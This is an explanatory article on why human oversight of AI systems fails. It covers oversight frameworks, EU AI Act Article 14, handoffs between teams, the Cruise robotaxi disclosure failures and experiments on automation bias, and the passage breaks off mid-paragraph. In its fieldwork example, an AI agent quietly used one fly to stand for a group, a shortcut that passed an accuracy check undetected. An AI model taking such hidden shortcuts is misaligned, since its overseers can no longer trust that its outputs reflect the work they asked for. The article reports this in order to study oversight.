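# Human failures in overseeing AI systems

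## What overseeing an AI system involves and what counts as a human failure

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means watching an AI system, noticing when it goes wrong, and correcting or stopping it. Organisations rely on it as a safeguard where software makes or prepares decisions with serious consequences, such as who gets a loan or which brain scan shows a bleed. Rules in the European Union and Canada call for it. Oversight fails easily. People accept false outputs, overturn correct ones, or see a problem but lack the means to act on it.

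Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring system from a software company and uses it to assess applications for consumer loans. The system gives each applicant a score, and the bank lends at 600 or above. One applicant should score 640, but her credit record still lists a debt that she repaid two years ago. The software also treats her change of employer in March as a loss of income, although her pay records are complete and correct. Each error lowers her score by 25 points, so she scores 590 and the system recommends refusal. An employee whose job is to confirm or overturn each recommendation sees the score and a one-line reason, and confirms the refusal in nine seconds. The bank expects this employee to process 120 files an hour, which allows thirty seconds for each, but reading a full credit record takes about four minutes.

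In this example, the software company is the developer, the organisation that builds the system. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that puts it to use. A bank that wrote its own software would be both. The employee is a reviewer, a person whose job is to check an AI system's outputs or actions. The refusal is an incident, an event in which an AI system causes harm or nearly does.

### Before, during and after use

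The bank had other chances to oversee the system besides those nine seconds. Before putting it to use, the bank could test it on old applications, choose the lending threshold, and decide which cases a person must see. During use, someone could stop a refusal before the letter went out. Afterwards, someone could review past refusals, correct the wrong ones, and look for the causes.

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a guide from the research institute Data Society, divides the supervision of AI agents into the same three practices, which it calls steering, real-time monitoring and post-hoc auditing. (An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using software tools.) Passi and Singh find that most research leans towards auditing, and that its simplest form, checking whether the output is accurate, can miss a great deal. In a computational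 biology laboratory where they did fieldwork, researchers had an agent compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The laboratory's norm is to compute an average for each fly and then average across the group, but the agent used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at about the group's speed, so the answer fell within the permitted tolerance, and the researchers discovered the shortcut only when they went through the agent's steps.

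A separate choice is how much of the output people look at. The bank in the example has a reviewer approve every decision. A person therefore sees each refusal, but the volume of applications limits how long the reviewer can spend on it.

The bank could instead let the system settle routine cases and have people watch for exceptions. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes one way to identify the exceptions. The system produces a set of possible answers that has at least a chosen probability of containing the correct one. If the set holds a single answer, the decision goes through automatically. If it holds several, a person chooses among them, and on some tasks people who choose from such a set are more accurate than people who choose freely. The weakness of this method is that no person reviews a case in which the system is confident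 but wrong, such as a clear refusal based on a stale debt.

People can also review totals without opening individual files. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates "real-time oversight", in which someone halts or overrides individual outputs, from "systemic oversight", in which people follow aggregate figures over days or weeks and then retrain the system or redesign the work around it. It adds a third layer for compliance officers, who enforce regulations and contracts. For the bank, totals would be the best way to find the fault in how the software reads a change of employer, because applicants who had recently changed jobs would show an unusually high refusal rate. A reviewer with one file could not see that pattern. But totals would not reveal one woman's repaid debt, and they would come too late for her application. Because the arrangements catch different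 errors, a deployer that picks only one will miss errors the others would catch.

### The conditions for effective oversight

Putting a person at any of these points achieves little unless they can do something useful there. Passi and Singh set out four components of effective oversight. Reviewers need to know enough about what the system can and cannot do, including how it tends to fail. They need to see enough of what the system is doing, in a form they can interpret. They need meaningful control over its behaviour, for instance through limits on the data and tools it may use. And they need to be able to intervene before a small divergence grows into a serious failure.

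The fourth depends on the other three. A pause button is of no use to someone who cannot tell what the system has done or when to press it. Yet in the agent systems that Passi and Singh observed, builders put most effort into intervention and some into control, and neglected knowledge and observation. They say this is partly because adding a confirmation prompt is easier than designing a usable account of what an agent did. The loan reviewer has the same problem. The button that overturns a refusal works, but the reviewer doesn't know that the software handles job changes poorly, can't see the credit record, and doesn't have the four minutes needed to read it.

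Sterz and colleagues, who come from computer science, philosophy, law and psychology, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk, and ask what a person must have in order to reduce it. They arrive at four conditions that are jointly necessary and sufficient:

- causal power, the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects;
- epistemic access, enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a risk and know what would avert it;
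- self-control, the ability to decide on a course of action and follow it through;
- fitting intentions, a will to reduce risk that also gives other people's interests their due.

The two accounts agree on the core components of oversight but treat time differently. Control in Passi and Singh's Data Society account is close to what Sterz and colleagues call causal power, and knowledge and observation together make up what they call epistemic access. Passi and Singh make timely intervention a separate component, while Sterz and colleagues list time pressure among the factors that weaken epistemic access and, when only a split second remains to press the button, causal power too.

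The larger difference is that self-control and fitting intentions have no counterpart in the Data Society version. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person who watches over a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that anyone's mind would wander. That person may have a working stop button and full information and still be ineffective. Intentions can fail for equally ordinary reasons. A personnel manager who must both recruit the best candidates and guard against unfair rankings has two duties that may conflict, and a loan reviewer with a bonus for speed would face a similar conflict. Both conditions depend on more than character. Of the sixteen factors that Sterz and colleagues list as helping or hindering oversight, five concern the technical design and five the working environment. The other six, which they class as individual, include training and exhaustion, which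 an employer largely determines, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it.

Sterz and colleagues define a morally responsible person as one who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control, so an effective reviewer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. By this definition, a reviewer who could not have known about an error is not morally responsible for missing it. The loan reviewer, who had thirty seconds and no credit record on the screen, has a strong case for not being blamed, but the bank's files show that a named employee confirmed the refusal. Madeleine Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control. Passi and Singh warn that current arrangements for AI agents push users into this position.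 Sterz and colleagues caution that their notion of responsibility is moral and does not carry over directly into law.

Neither list comes from an experiment. Passi and Singh draw on prior research and fieldwork that includes a single laboratory, while Sterz and colleagues synthesize several literatures. Sterz and colleagues concede that words such as "sufficient" leave a good deal open, but they regard this as a strength because a factory robot and a university admissions tool require different things from a reviewer. The open wording also lets a deployer declare the conditions met without showing that anyone catches errors. Gaube and colleagues define effectiveness by results, as a reduction in the likelihood and severity of harm, and distinguish three levels of ambition. The least demanding is handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence.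 Error detection is more demanding, because the person must identify wrong outputs and decide whether to override them. The most demanding is synergy, in which the person corrects wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone, well enough that human and machine together outperform either alone. A loan reviewer who overturned every refusal would catch every wrongful one but would not achieve synergy, because they would also overturn the correct refusals.

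### Data, algorithm and human failures

When oversight fails, people tend to ask whether the data, the software or a person was at fault. A failure is a data failure if wrong, missing or unrepresentative data contributed to it, in training or in use. It is an algorithm failure if the model or its software produced a wrong result from adequate data. It is a human failure if an act, omission or judgement by people responsible for the system contributed to it.

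The refused loan involved all three kinds of failure. The credit record listed a debt that no longer existed, which is a data failure. The pay records were correct but the software drew the wrong conclusion from them, which is an algorithm failure. The reviewer then confirmed the result without opening the record, which is a human failure. If either of the first two faults had been absent, the applicant would have scored 615 and received the loan. Even with both present, a reviewer who read the file carefully could have prevented the refusal. Each fault was necessary and none was enough alone, so there is no good way to single out one as the cause. Investigators have methods for assigning cause, but any tally that allows only one cause per incident will depend on a convention about which to count.

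Somebody also failed to update the credit record, and somebody wrote and tested the software. If every human contribution counts equally, nearly all failures become human failures and the label is of little use. The psychologist James Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, distinguished active failures from latent ones. An active failure is an error or violation with an immediate bad effect, usually committed by people in direct contact with the system, such as pilots or control-room staff. A latent failure is a decision or action whose damage may lie dormant for a long time, until it combines with a local trigger. It typically originates with designers, managers, regulators or maintenance staff. The nine-second confirmation was an active failure, while the quota of 120 files an hour and the screen without a credit record were latent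 failures that existed before this applicant filled in a form.

Ten years later, Reason (2000), in *Human error*, wrote of latent "conditions" because the decisions behind them may or may not be mistaken. Managers who set a quota when most files were simple may have made a sensible choice. Latent conditions provoke errors in the workplace, through time pressure, fatigue or poor equipment, and leave lasting holes in the defences, such as alarms that nobody trusts. Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes open, close and shift. An accident happens when holes in many slices line up for a moment. The same circumstances tend to provoke the same error in different people, so if the bank replaced its reviewer and kept the quota, the next reviewer would probably confirm the refusal too.

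Reason's evidence for the importance of latent failures came from nuclear power. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, analysed 180 reports of significant events from 1983 and 1984 and identified 387 root causes. Human performance problems made up 52 per cent of these and design deficiencies 33 per cent. Reason judged that at least 92 per cent of the causes were man-made but that operators had initiated only about 8 per cent. The 8 per cent figure partly depends on how the causes were classified. It equals the share of a single subcategory, failure to follow procedures, which made up 16 per cent of the human performance problems, so an operator who erred while using a bad manual probably counts under documentation. The figures describe reactors of forty years ago and should not be taken as estimates for AI.

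Reason recognised that the idea of latent failures would be of little use if people could identify them only after an accident had shown them where to look. In AI oversight, some are visible beforehand. Before the first refusal goes out, for example, anyone can compare the thirty seconds with the four minutes.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act legally requires several of the conditions for effective oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as consolidated on 27 July 2026, providers (developers who put a system on the market or into service) must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the measures must be proportionate to the system's risks,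 autonomy and context of use. The provider either builds these measures into the system or identifies them for the deployer to carry out.

Article 14 then requires the system to enable reviewers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its capacities and limitations, monitor its operation, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, override that output or decide not to use the system, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, unless EU or national law treats this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training,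 authority and support.

Sterz and colleagues examined the same five-point list shortly before the Act's adoption. They found that it covered causal power and epistemic access well but fitting intentions hardly at all, as one would expect of a law about conduct. They also pointed out that the list covers the system's output but not its input. A reviewer at the bank could interpret a score of 590 correctly without knowing that it rested on a debt repaid two years earlier. Article 26 requires deployers to ensure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative, but only to the extent that they control it, and a bank may not control what a credit agency records. Neither article mentions how much time a reviewer has for each case, though a court might interpret "effectively" or "necessary support" as requiring enough of it.

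No court will have occasion to rule on Article 14 soon, because the European Union has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, including this one. The postponement came in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which left the wording of Article 14 unchanged. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same two dates. Under the original schedule, all of the Act's rules would have applied by 2 August 2027. The legislators said they postponed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which had made compliance more burdensome than they expected.

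The European Commission's *Essential Services* page confirms that credit scoring for consumer loans falls under Annex III, so the earlier date applies to the bank's system. The duties may still not apply to it, because a high-risk system already in service before that date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is a system intended for use by public authorities, whose provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

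## Dividing responsibility between teams

The AI Act places its duties on companies, and each company has to divide the work among its teams. In the loan example, the software company has a data team that gathers past loan records, a modelling team that trains the scoring model, and engineers who build the product around it. At the bank, lawyers and risk staff approve the product, the lending department runs it, and customer support answers complaints. A handoff is the passing of work, information or responsibility from one team to another. Even if each team does its own job well, the bank can still refuse a creditworthy applicant because something one team knew never reached the team that needed it.

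### From data collection to customer support

Suppose the data team stores pay records by employer. When someone changes jobs, one series of payments ends and another begins. The data team knows this but doesn't write it down. The modellers see only a series that stops, and their model learns to treat it as lost income. To prevent this, the data has to come with a description of every field, covering what it means, where it came from, how old it may be, and which kinds of applicant are missing. The data team has to be responsible for that description because no later team can reconstruct it.

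The modellers test the model's accuracy on old applications and then pass it to the engineers, who test that the product returns a score for every application. Neither team tests how the product treats people who have just changed jobs, because each assumes the other does. The modellers should give the engineers their results for different groups of applicants, along with the cases where they don't trust the model, and one named person should be responsible for testing the whole product.

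One team can also mistake another team's estimate for a fact. Iyer (2026), in *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams*, cites Australia's Robodebt scheme, in which an automated debt-recovery system treated averaged estimates of people's fortnightly income as their actual income. The government raised about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts. Robodebt used simple arithmetic rather than a learned model, but a bank can make the same mistake with a credit score. If the score is uncertain by 20 points either way, 590 and 610 hardly differ, yet a bank whose cutoff falls between them will refuse one applicant and accept the other.

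Next, the bank's lawyers and risk staff read a summary of the product and approve it on condition that a person checks every refusal. They expect that person to read the file, but the lending department receives only the words "human review required" and sets its quota of 120 files an hour. The lawyers should have explained what the check was for, and someone who controls staffing should have been responsible for the condition, since only that person can meet it.

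After release, customer support is the first to hear of trouble. A support employee may take five calls in a month from people the bank refused soon after they changed jobs. Her form has a box for "disputes decision" but none for "possible fault in the system", and her supervisor cannot suspend the system. Support staff need a list of the product's known weaknesses and a direct route to someone who can pause it. The modellers need counts of complaints by type.

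Conflicting targets make this worse. The bank may judge its lending department on files processed, its risk staff on defaults and its support staff on call length. A wrongly refused applicant never takes out the loan and so never defaults, which means none of these measures reveals the mistake. Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, warned at a workshop in June 2024 that rewarding people for being accident-free can also discourage them from reporting accidents. Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School added other reasons people keep quiet, including oppressive hierarchies and a fear of seeming incompetent or negative. The National Academies published the workshop's proceedings as *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025).

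### What practitioners report

Practitioners describe many of the same problems in interviews. For *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (2021), Nahar, Lewis and colleagues interviewed 45 people from 28 organisations that had deployed machine-learning products or planned to. Only six of the organisations were big technology companies. Collaboration was particularly difficult when teams worked out what the product required of the model, negotiated the quality and quantity of training data, and combined the data scientists' work with the software engineers'. Smaller organisations and newcomers to machine learning struggled more.

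One of the 28 organisations was in much the same position as the bank. It wanted a quality-control product for its production process and had left the model to four data scientists at another company. It gave them confidential data and received a working model, but the two sides dealt with each other distantly and formally. In another organisation, the only data scientist in a team of eight felt somewhat isolated, and the team received feedback on its product only when something went wrong.

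The sample leans towards people who build models, with 23 of the 45 interviewees in roles focused on machine learning. Nahar and colleagues interviewed few managers, no dedicated data specialists and no clients, so their account of data handoffs comes mainly from the people who received the data. They did not measure how often a failed handoff led to harm. They sent their draft to the interviewees, and the ten who replied all broadly agreed with it.

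Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness*, held interviews and workshops with practitioners from various roles and companies. They found that some people did "bridging" work, helping teams overcome the barriers between them, and that companies under-recognised this work. Practitioners also "piggybacked" fairness work on existing initiatives. Both habits get work done that might otherwise not happen, but they are fragile. For example, a company that relies on an unofficial go-between loses the link between teams when that person leaves.

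More recent work supports this picture, though with weaker evidence than interviews. At the National Academies workshop, Melissa Valentine of Stanford University described data scientists who worked closely with users but had less authority than others in their team, and so had to compromise on practices they thought important. This is only one example, but it suggests that better communication would not have been enough, since colleagues with more power could still overrule the data scientists. In the opinion piece *Humans-around-the-loop*, Isabella Banks (2026) argues that the quality of oversight depends on how the professionals who use a system relate to one another, to its developers, and to the people it affects.

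Iyer revises the older picture more substantially. In the teams of 2021, people at least handed work over to each other, but a company that runs AI agents may find that their behaviour has changed because an outside provider updated the model without announcing it. When an agent does harm, responsibility might lie with the people behind the model, the author of the agent's instructions, the owner of a tool it used, or the manager who approved it. Iyer scored how well different team structures would detect, contain and escalate a set of failures. The worst gaps appeared where one team's uncertain outputs fed another team's system that expected exact ones. These results come from a model of teams, not observations of real ones, and Iyer shows that the main finding does not hold without the assumption that the boundaries between teams have no named owners.

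### The Cruise robotaxi accident

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a driverless taxi, and fled. The taxi belonged to Cruise, in which General Motors held a stake of about 79 per cent. The taxi hit her, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, and then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived.

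Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to establish what Cruise had told the authorities. The firm collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, and Cruise (2024) filed the resulting report with a California regulator. A technical appendix by the engineering firm Exponent explains why the car dragged the woman. She lay low in the road, where the laser sensors picked up little except a raised leg, and the software wrongly placed her at the side of the car. It therefore directed the car to pull out of traffic instead of making an emergency stop. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, so this was an algorithm failure, and the human failures came afterwards.

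The first people with evidence of the dragging had little authority. A contractor at the scene saw blood and skin two to three car lengths from where the taxi had stopped, and photographed the trail. Someone told him to bring his phone to Cruise's premises instead of posting the pictures in the usual channel. He assumed this was to protect the woman's privacy. The pictures were in a company database by 2:23 a.m. More than 100 employees opened that database from 5:11 a.m. onwards, but Quinn Emanuel could not tell whether anyone looked at the pictures. Notes from Cruise's later review record that one remote operator in Arizona had seen and heard bumps and that another had seen the car pulling over. Nobody interviewed them before 10 October, and Fortune (2024) reports that the investigation never settled what the remote team saw.

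The engineers were the next to learn of the dragging. The director of systems integrity worked it out from technical data and, at 3:45 a.m., posted a message about it in an online "war room" with 77 people. The car's full 45-second video had been available since 2:14 a.m., but staff received no alert until 6:28, after the rest of the car's data had uploaded. A crisis meeting of more than 100 people discussed the dragging at 6:00, and senior leaders discussed it at 6:45.

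By then the communications team had drafted a statement for reporters that the taxi "came to a complete stop immediately" after hitting the woman. The team wrote it shortly after midnight, not knowing it was wrong. But the leaders were preoccupied with press reports that blamed Cruise for the first collision, and they decided not to amend their account. The team kept giving reporters the statement well into the afternoon, although senior members now knew it was false.

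For officials, the plan was to play the full video, let it speak for itself, and wait for questions. The director of systems integrity played it from a home computer with a poor internet connection. The results differed sharply between agencies:

| Authority | What it learned from Cruise on 3 October | When it received the full video |
|---|---|---|
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator | The video kept failing in the meeting, nobody mentioned the dragging, and the written report omitted it | 3 October, after the meeting |
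| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Nobody mentioned the dragging; officials say the video they saw ended at the first stop | 13 October |
| California Public Utilities Commission | A telephone call that omitted the dragging | 19 October |
| City transport, police and fire departments | The video played properly; officials noticed the movement and asked about it | Shown in full on 3 October |

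Before the NHTSA meeting, Cruise's deputy general counsel had called the car's movement the "biggest issue", and the team had prepared an answer about it, but didn't give it because nobody asked. The chief legal officer told investigators that he didn't know about the dragging when he went into the DMV meeting an hour later. Two of the four employees who briefed the city departments had never seen the full video.

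The written reports omitted the dragging through more ordinary mistakes. NHTSA required the first report within a day, and Cruise had assigned it to a paralegal who did not know about the dragging. He sent his draft for approval to three colleagues, including the deputy general counsel. His word "launching" was changed to "deflecting" in the final version, but nobody discussed whether to add the dragging. For the ten-day report, he asked colleagues for any updates on the incident, and in particular on the pedestrian. One replied "Unfortunately no", referring to the pedestrian's medical condition. The paralegal thought the reply covered the incident as well and reported no updates. Company policy required a second person's approval only if he decided that something had changed.

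One warning did reach people with authority. Shortly after noon on 3 October, safety and engineering staff asked senior leaders whether to ground the fleet until a fix was ready. The chief executive and chief operating officer decided the data did not justify grounding the fleet. That evening the company disbanded the war room. Several employees proposed a smaller group to keep following the accident, and the chief legal officer liked the idea, but nobody set it up.

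Quinn Emanuel concluded that there was "no captain of the ship" and blamed poor leadership, mistaken judgement, weak coordination and an adversarial attitude to regulators. The firm found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators, although two senior employees reportedly felt relieved that the DMV had missed the dragging. This finding was provisional, and the firm, which was working for Cruise and GM, had not interviewed any regulators. Ten months later, Cruise admitted a charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, 2024). The admission binds the company and does not settle what any one employee intended, but it makes it harder to blame poor coordination alone. Better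 handoffs between teams help only if the people involved want to pass the information on.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, after learning of the dragging from another agency. Cruise then paused driverless operations everywhere and recalled 950 vehicles. In December it announced that it would cut 24 per cent of its workforce, and eleven employees who had been directly or indirectly involved in the briefings left.

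Cruise's official penalties totaled $2,112,500. The largest was the $1.5 million in NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2024), and the criminal case added a $500,000 fine under an agreement that defers prosecution for three years. The Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) ordered Cruise to show why it should not face sanctions. Cruise offered $75,000, and the commission asked why it should not pay more. The final penalty was $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which Cruise withheld information (Claims Journal, 2024). SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian Dragging Incident* (2024) reports that Cruise also settled with the pedestrian for $8 million, but that money compensated her for her injuries, so it is a poor measure of what the failed disclosures cost the company.

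GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024. It had put more than $10 billion into Cruise since 2016, and Cruise lost $3.48 billion in 2023, according to Wessling (2024) in *GM will no longer fund Cruise's robotaxi development*. GM expected to save $1 billion a year by ending the funding, according to IoT World Today's *GM to Save $1B Annually by Pulling Plug on Self-Driving Taxis*. GM attributed its decision to the time and resources the business would need and to growing competition, ABC News reported in *GM to retreat from robotaxis*. The accident and its aftermath may have contributed, but the published figures don't measure by how much, or how much the failed handoffs cost.

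### Remedies and the evidence for them

Companies can try to close such gaps with one named owner, a joint release board, written handoff records, or independent risk and audit staff. The evidence for all four is thin, since Nahar and colleagues, Iyer, and Quinn Emanuel each recommend remedies they did not test. The Cruise case is therefore useful mainly for showing where each remedy might have helped and where it would have failed.

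The simplest way to divide responsibility is to name an owner. Quinn Emanuel recommended one for crises, and at the National Academies workshop Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued for a chief AI officer in every organisation whose AI could cause harm. Iyer would also assign owners to the boundaries between teams, which fall outside any one component. At Cruise, nobody was in charge of what regulators were told. Press communications did have an owner, the chief executive, who reportedly insisted on approving everything sent to the media, but reporters still received the least accurate account of anyone. A named owner can end confusion over who must act, but nobody then checks that person's bad judgement.

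A joint release board provides some of that check. It brings data, engineering, legal and operations staff together before a launch, so that the lawyers learn of the quota and the lending department learns what the lawyers meant by a review. The nearest thing to evidence is Cruise's approval rule for accident reports, which required the agreement of the deputy general counsel and the communications director but not of an engineer. Quinn Emanuel proposed that a senior engineer or chief safety officer and a regulatory lawyer approve every report. An engineer would probably have added the dragging, which the first report left out. Yet the deputy general counsel already knew about it, and NHTSA explicitly asked for post-crash details on its form, though some employees thought the form covered only the collision. A second signature helps if the signer has to answer a specific question, such as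 what the car did after the impact.

Written records have the broadest support among researchers. Nahar and colleagues urge teams to document responsibilities and interfaces, and *An Exploratory Study of V-Model in Building ML-Enabled Software* (2023) recommends documents for the whole system and each of its parts, with owners who approve them, a record of changes, and terms that every role understands. This is difficult when engineers are scarce. A practitioner in the 2023 study described having one software engineer for every four machine-learning scientists, which left the engineers little time to help. Cruise had plenty of records, including the photographs in the database and the engineer's message in the war room, but no named person had to confirm reading either one. The company also had a written plan for serious incidents, but at least one employee said colleagues abandoned it as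 "too manually intensive". Short records that somebody must acknowledge are therefore probably more useful than complete records that nobody is required to read.

Independent staff can catch what the people involved have stopped noticing. Cruise's first complete written report came on 3 November, after GM, which was less directly involved in the crisis, urged it to review the matter. When Cruise later reviewed all its earlier crash reports, it added missing details to four others, according to NHTSA. Both examples support some form of audit, but the corrections came a month or more after the accident. Reviews may also be only partly independent. Cruise's owners commissioned the main investigation, and SFist reports that state regulators rejected calls for a separate one.

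Adding committees can diffuse responsibility, because the more people who might act, the easier it is for each to assume that someone else has. Cruise is good evidence of this risk. More than 200 employees passed through the war room and over 100 attended the crisis meeting, but no one made sure that regulators learned what most of those present had heard. Quinn Emanuel called the crisis team too large, amorphous and disempowered. A lone manager, however, would have known too little, since the relevant knowledge was spread across a contractor, remote operators, engineers and lawyers. The firm recommended a small crisis team drawn from several disciplines, with the power to act. A board should therefore collect objections while one person decides and signs. A company should not create a committee unless it can say what the committee would be able to stop.

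### A responsibility table for one release

Suppose the bank plans to release a new version of its scoring system on 1 June. The bank lists the conditions the release must meet and, for each one, asks who checks it, who can delay the release over it, and what those people pass on.

| Condition | Who checks it | Who can delay the release | What they hand on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every data field has a written meaning and date | Software company's data team | Software company's head of data | Field descriptions, to the modellers |
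| Scores are accurate for people who recently changed jobs | Software company's modellers | Bank's head of credit risk | Results by group, to the bank |
| The bank's use of the data is lawful | Bank's lawyers | Bank's general counsel | Conditions and the reason for each, to lending |
| Complaints reach someone who can pause the system | Customer support manager | Bank's head of lending | Weekly counts by type, to credit risk and the modellers |
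| **Gap:** reviewers have time to read the credit record | Lawyers assume lending does; lending assumes the software company did | Nobody | Nothing |
| **Repair:** reviewers have time to read the credit record | Lending supervisor, who times 50 full readings | Bank's head of lending | Timings and staffing decision, to the lawyers |

The gap was easy to miss because every team in the first draft could point to a reviewer. The revision makes the head of lending, who sets the quota and controls the staffing budget, responsible for meeting the lawyers' condition. If the timings confirm that a full reading takes four minutes, the 120 files that arrive each hour need eight hours of reading. The head of lending then has to assign eight reviewers instead of the current one, send fewer files for human review, or postpone the release. Before the system goes live, the lawyers confirm in writing that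 the choice meets their condition.

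## Designing the reviewer's job so that errors are caught

With eight reviewers, the bank can give every file the four minutes that a full reading takes. Catching the errors then depends on how the bank sets up the reviewers' work. People who check a machine's answers tend to make certain mistakes even when they are skilled, rested and free to disagree, and some of the most obvious remedies have done poorly in experiments.

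### How a reviewer comes to miss an error

Suppose one of the eight reviewers opens the file of the applicant who changed jobs in March. The screen shows "590, refuse, loss of income" before it shows any evidence, and the reviewer starts from that answer. Psychologists call this anchoring. The reviewer checks the pay records for a loss of income, finds payments that stop in March, and takes this as confirmation. Someone who had started from the records would probably have noticed the new employer's payments in April.

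The system's past success makes the reviewer less inclined to keep checking its work. If the system is right about 95 files in 100, a reviewer who reads every file in full spends 80 minutes for each error found. After a few hundred correct recommendations, skimming starts to feel reasonable, and on most days nothing visibly goes wrong. Attention also fades over a shift of near-identical files. A reviewer who suspects an error still needs time to investigate and authority to act. If confirming a refusal takes one click but overturning it takes a written justification and a supervisor's signature, reviewers will let some refusals stand despite their doubts.

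Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* offers a simple model of why a more accurate machine can reduce effort. A recruiter must decide whether a job candidate is good and, after seeing the machine's signal, believes the answer is yes with probability p. If the recruiter picks the likelier answer without checking the application, the chance of being right is the larger of p and 1 − p. Checking guarantees the right answer but takes effort C, on a scale where a correct decision is worth 1. The recruiter therefore checks only if p lies between C and 1 − C. If C is 0.1, a recruiter who is 85 per cent sure checks, but one who is 95 per cent sure does not.

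A more accurate machine leaves fewer cases in the range that the recruiter checks, so some of its remaining errors go through. In the model, the combined accuracy of recruiter and machine is perfect when the machine is useless, because the recruiter checks everything. It is also perfect when the machine is flawless, but lower in between. The model overstates the recruiter's accuracy by assuming that checking always gives the right answer, but Dell'Acqua argues that the tension between machine accuracy and checking would remain without this assumption.

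### Separating automation bias from other causes

An employer who sees only the missed error cannot tell which part of this process failed. It matters, because training does nothing for a reviewer who lacks authority, and a rest break does nothing for one who never learned to read a pay record. The bank could test for each cause separately:

| Cause | What it would look like in the loan case | How the bank could test for it |
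|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | The reviewer would have approved the applicant without the score on the screen | Compare decisions on similar files with and without the recommendation |
| Fatigue | The reviewer catches such errors at 9 a.m. but not at 4 p.m. | Compare accuracy by hour on files with the recommendation hidden |
| Lack of skill | The reviewer cannot follow a pay record across a change of employer | Hide the recommendation and remove the time limit |
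| Lack of time | The reviewer finds the error in four minutes but not in thirty seconds | Vary the time allowed |
| Lack of power | The reviewer thinks the refusal is wrong and confirms it anyway | Compare private opinions with recorded decisions |

Automation bias may be stronger in tired or inexperienced reviewers, because they have more reason to rely on the machine.

### Experiments on automation bias

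A trial with heart sounds comes close to isolating automation bias. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians to classify 40 recordings as normal or abnormal with an AI system's help. The researchers told them the system was 96 per cent accurate, but set its recommendations to be right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as a further sign of malfunction. Half the physicians saw the recommendation first. The others had to classify each recording themselves before seeing it, and could then revise their answer.

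The physicians' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. From the second block onwards, assisted answers were less accurate than unaided ones. Fatigue and lack of skill do not explain the fall, because the physicians who judged first gave unaided answers that stayed about as accurate throughout. Lack of time or authority does not explain it either, because the physicians could replay each recording as often as they liked and had the final say.

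In the last block, every recommendation was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so physicians were right exactly when they overrode the system. Their accuracy was therefore also their detection rate, the share of the AI's errors that a reviewer catches. It was 58 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants reported without prompting that the system had become less reliable, and 18 did so when asked directly about changes. Those who judged first lost confidence in their own unaided answers sooner than they lost trust in the system. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the system's advertised accuracy led physicians to doubt themselves first. Eighteen of the participants were final-year medical students, though experience made no difference to the results. Real malfunctions may be subtler than a collapse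 from 90 per cent to zero, and a physician on a ward would have other information about the patient.

The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience gave radiologists some protection against wrong suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones.

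In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether people stop trusting a faulty system once they see the results of following it. They recruited 223 people who identified themselves as physicians on an online survey platform. Each participant treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. After every decision, the participant learned whether the patient had recovered.

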